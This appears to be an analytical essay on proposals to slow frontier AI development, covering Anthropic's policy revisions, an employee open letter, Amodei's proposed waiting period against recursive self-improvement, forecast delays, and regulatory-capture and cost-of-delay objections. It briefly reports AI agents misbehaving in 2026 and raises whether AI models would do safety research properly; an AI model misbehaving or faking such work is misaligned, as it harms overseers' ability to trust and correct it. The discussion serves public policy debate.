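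More importantly, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that version 3 of the company's policy abandons its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are acceptable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Calvin also objected that a second, weaker set of rules has no binding provisions on internal use, where automated AI research happens. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety, such as supporting a California AI law and running strict filters against biological misuse.

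Flexible thresholds are useful when nobody knows how to measure the danger, since a fixed one could halt development unnecessarily. But the purpose of setting a threshold in advance is to limit what a company can do under competitive pressure, and a threshold won't reliably make a company wait if the company can change it when it is about to be reached.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted the American government to help create tools for slowing AI down if necessary. The letter says society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026).

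Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and said its own research on RSI pointed to the same need.

The letter asked for the ability to slow down, which many people can support without agreeing on when to use it. Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

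In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. They also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law with five parts. AI companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let outsiders test it, and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, and include wider measures to slow frontier development. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was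 unacceptable.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make later models more capable. An expert agency could make the wait much longer.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, will also try a 14-day version of the wait and has delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work.

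On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. So the heads of the leading labs now publicly accept much of the case for slowing down, but most of what they want depends on governments.

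### How much time the waits would buy

Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod", like the ones that controlled the reaction in Fermi's pile. In the growth models, the waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which rules out an asymptote but not large improvements.

The wait doesn't stop research, because the lab can continue with its previous model. Suppose a lab produces a better model every 30 days, and each one makes research 10% faster. A 60-day wait keeps the lab two models behind, so its research runs at about 83% of its speed without the wait. If a better model arrived every week, the lab would be more than eight models behind, and research would initially run at about 44% of full speed. The wait therefore slows research only a little while progress is slow and much more as progress accelerates, as a safeguard against takeoff should.

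Forecasters have estimated the resulting delays with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the project's own figures, which are medians with wide uncertainty. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two sets of figures aren't independent.

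| Measure | Delay according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| A 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| A 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 126 days |

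The six-week delay gains so little time because it postpones one training run while research continues. When the run starts, it can use whatever the lab has learned in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a one-week effect would be small compared with the six-week delay.

Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because rival labs are so close together. Both judgements can be right, because a six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives, particularly if other labs don't wait.

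In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. As Gould and Bostock point out, his proposed wait would add much less time than that, since even 126 days is only about a third of a year.

The estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are also generous in assuming that every small improvement has to wait. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a lab could comply while making ten small improvements to a model and using each one immediately. An agency enforcing the rule would need a good definition of "significantly", which brings back the problem of measurement.

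Lifland supports the wait but wants it longer. He would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, because that limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of how dangerous a model is. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

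### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that testing and audits have fixed costs that a large lab with a single family of models can afford, but that a small company adapting models for particular businesses might not be able to.

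This is a good argument against making everyone follow the same rules. A $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a company that brings in $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that brings in $10 billion. It is a weaker argument against the waiting period, which applies only to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. Few small companies would have to wait, and most of the burden would fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals.

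Anthropic's own actions give a more specific reason for suspicion. A draft bill by the company, leaked earlier in the autumn, would have overridden a good deal of state law on AI. Mowshowitz judged that it wasn't clearly better than no law at all. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He published this less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company had more reason than ever to care how regulation would affect its rivals.

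It is better to judge a rule by whether it would bind the company that proposed it than by the company's motive, which doesn't show that the rule is bad. A waiting period would bind the company that proposed it.

Exempting small models completely would have its own risks, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about this.

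### The case that people will have time

Critics of the whole argument think progress will be gradual enough to give plenty of warning. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since people already use each generation of models to write code for the next. Researchers have also tried for years to get models to train and improve other models, but he thinks this has produced only minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Scribner mentions other critics who see the recent milestones as a sign that AI is automating coding and not much else.

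AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. Chan and colleagues say this would give society more time to respond. Even a generally superhuman AI might not transform technology quickly, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

The events of 2026 are good evidence for this view. AI agents misbehaved in ways that were serious but not catastrophic, people noticed, and the labs slowed some of their training. The heads of the main labs also asked for laws to restrain them, which few people would have predicted a year earlier.

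But a warning is useful only if people have time to act on it. Four months after the employees' letter, the response was a voluntary accord, some short delays and several essays. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues in the same Fortune article that the companies are now much closer to the bigger leaps, and that the process gets faster as AI does more of the work. If he is right, people will have less time to respond to later warnings than they had in 2026.

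A stronger objection is that the same AI that speeds up capability research can also speed up safety research. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending people against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Claude-based agents have already run nearly all of one safety research project, though their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Lifland doubts that such help will be enough. Even with AI doing some of the research, he doesn't think we are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence.

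Whether AI helps safety enough depends partly on what people ask it to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could use tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power to steer AI towards safety research. A waiting period could also have this effect. For 60 to 90 days, Amodei's version would stop a company from using its new model to make later models more capable, but it doesn't seem to stop the company from using the model for safety research.

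Having AI models do safety research would address the worry that it falls behind capabilities research, but some research advances both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety and also makes the model a better research assistant. The model would also have to do the safety work properly, and people would need a way to check that it had.

The remaining objection is that delay could do harm. Bostrom argues that sound policy has to weigh a technology's benefits as well as its risks. AI might cure diseases years or decades earlier than people would without it, so people could die because of a delay.

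The number of lives lost to a delay depends heavily on its length. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. A 126-day waiting period would then lose about 345,000 lives. If going ahead without the delay risks a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, as long as it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about one in 23,000. If AI would save 50 million lives a year, the same delay has to lower that probability by about 0.2 percentage points, and a 20-year delay has to lower it by 12.5 percentage points.

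Short waits are therefore easy to justify if they reduce the risk at all, while very long ones are justified only if the estimated danger is high. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is high, and Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. These calculations include only people alive today. Including future generations would make both extinction and lost progress worse.

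A delay could also make things worse. If only the careful companies wait, a less careful one may take the lead. Amodei opposes stopping altogether partly for this reason, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Chan and colleagues add that a government with the power to slow research could abuse it by slowing every company except one it favours. Both problems are reasons to apply any delay to everyone and to let outsiders verify it.

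Chan and colleagues want governments to work now on ways to verify such agreements, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Labs could also prepare by deciding how they will use the time. Anthropic has named two uses for its six weeks: better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Internal evaluators could check in January whether either has improved.
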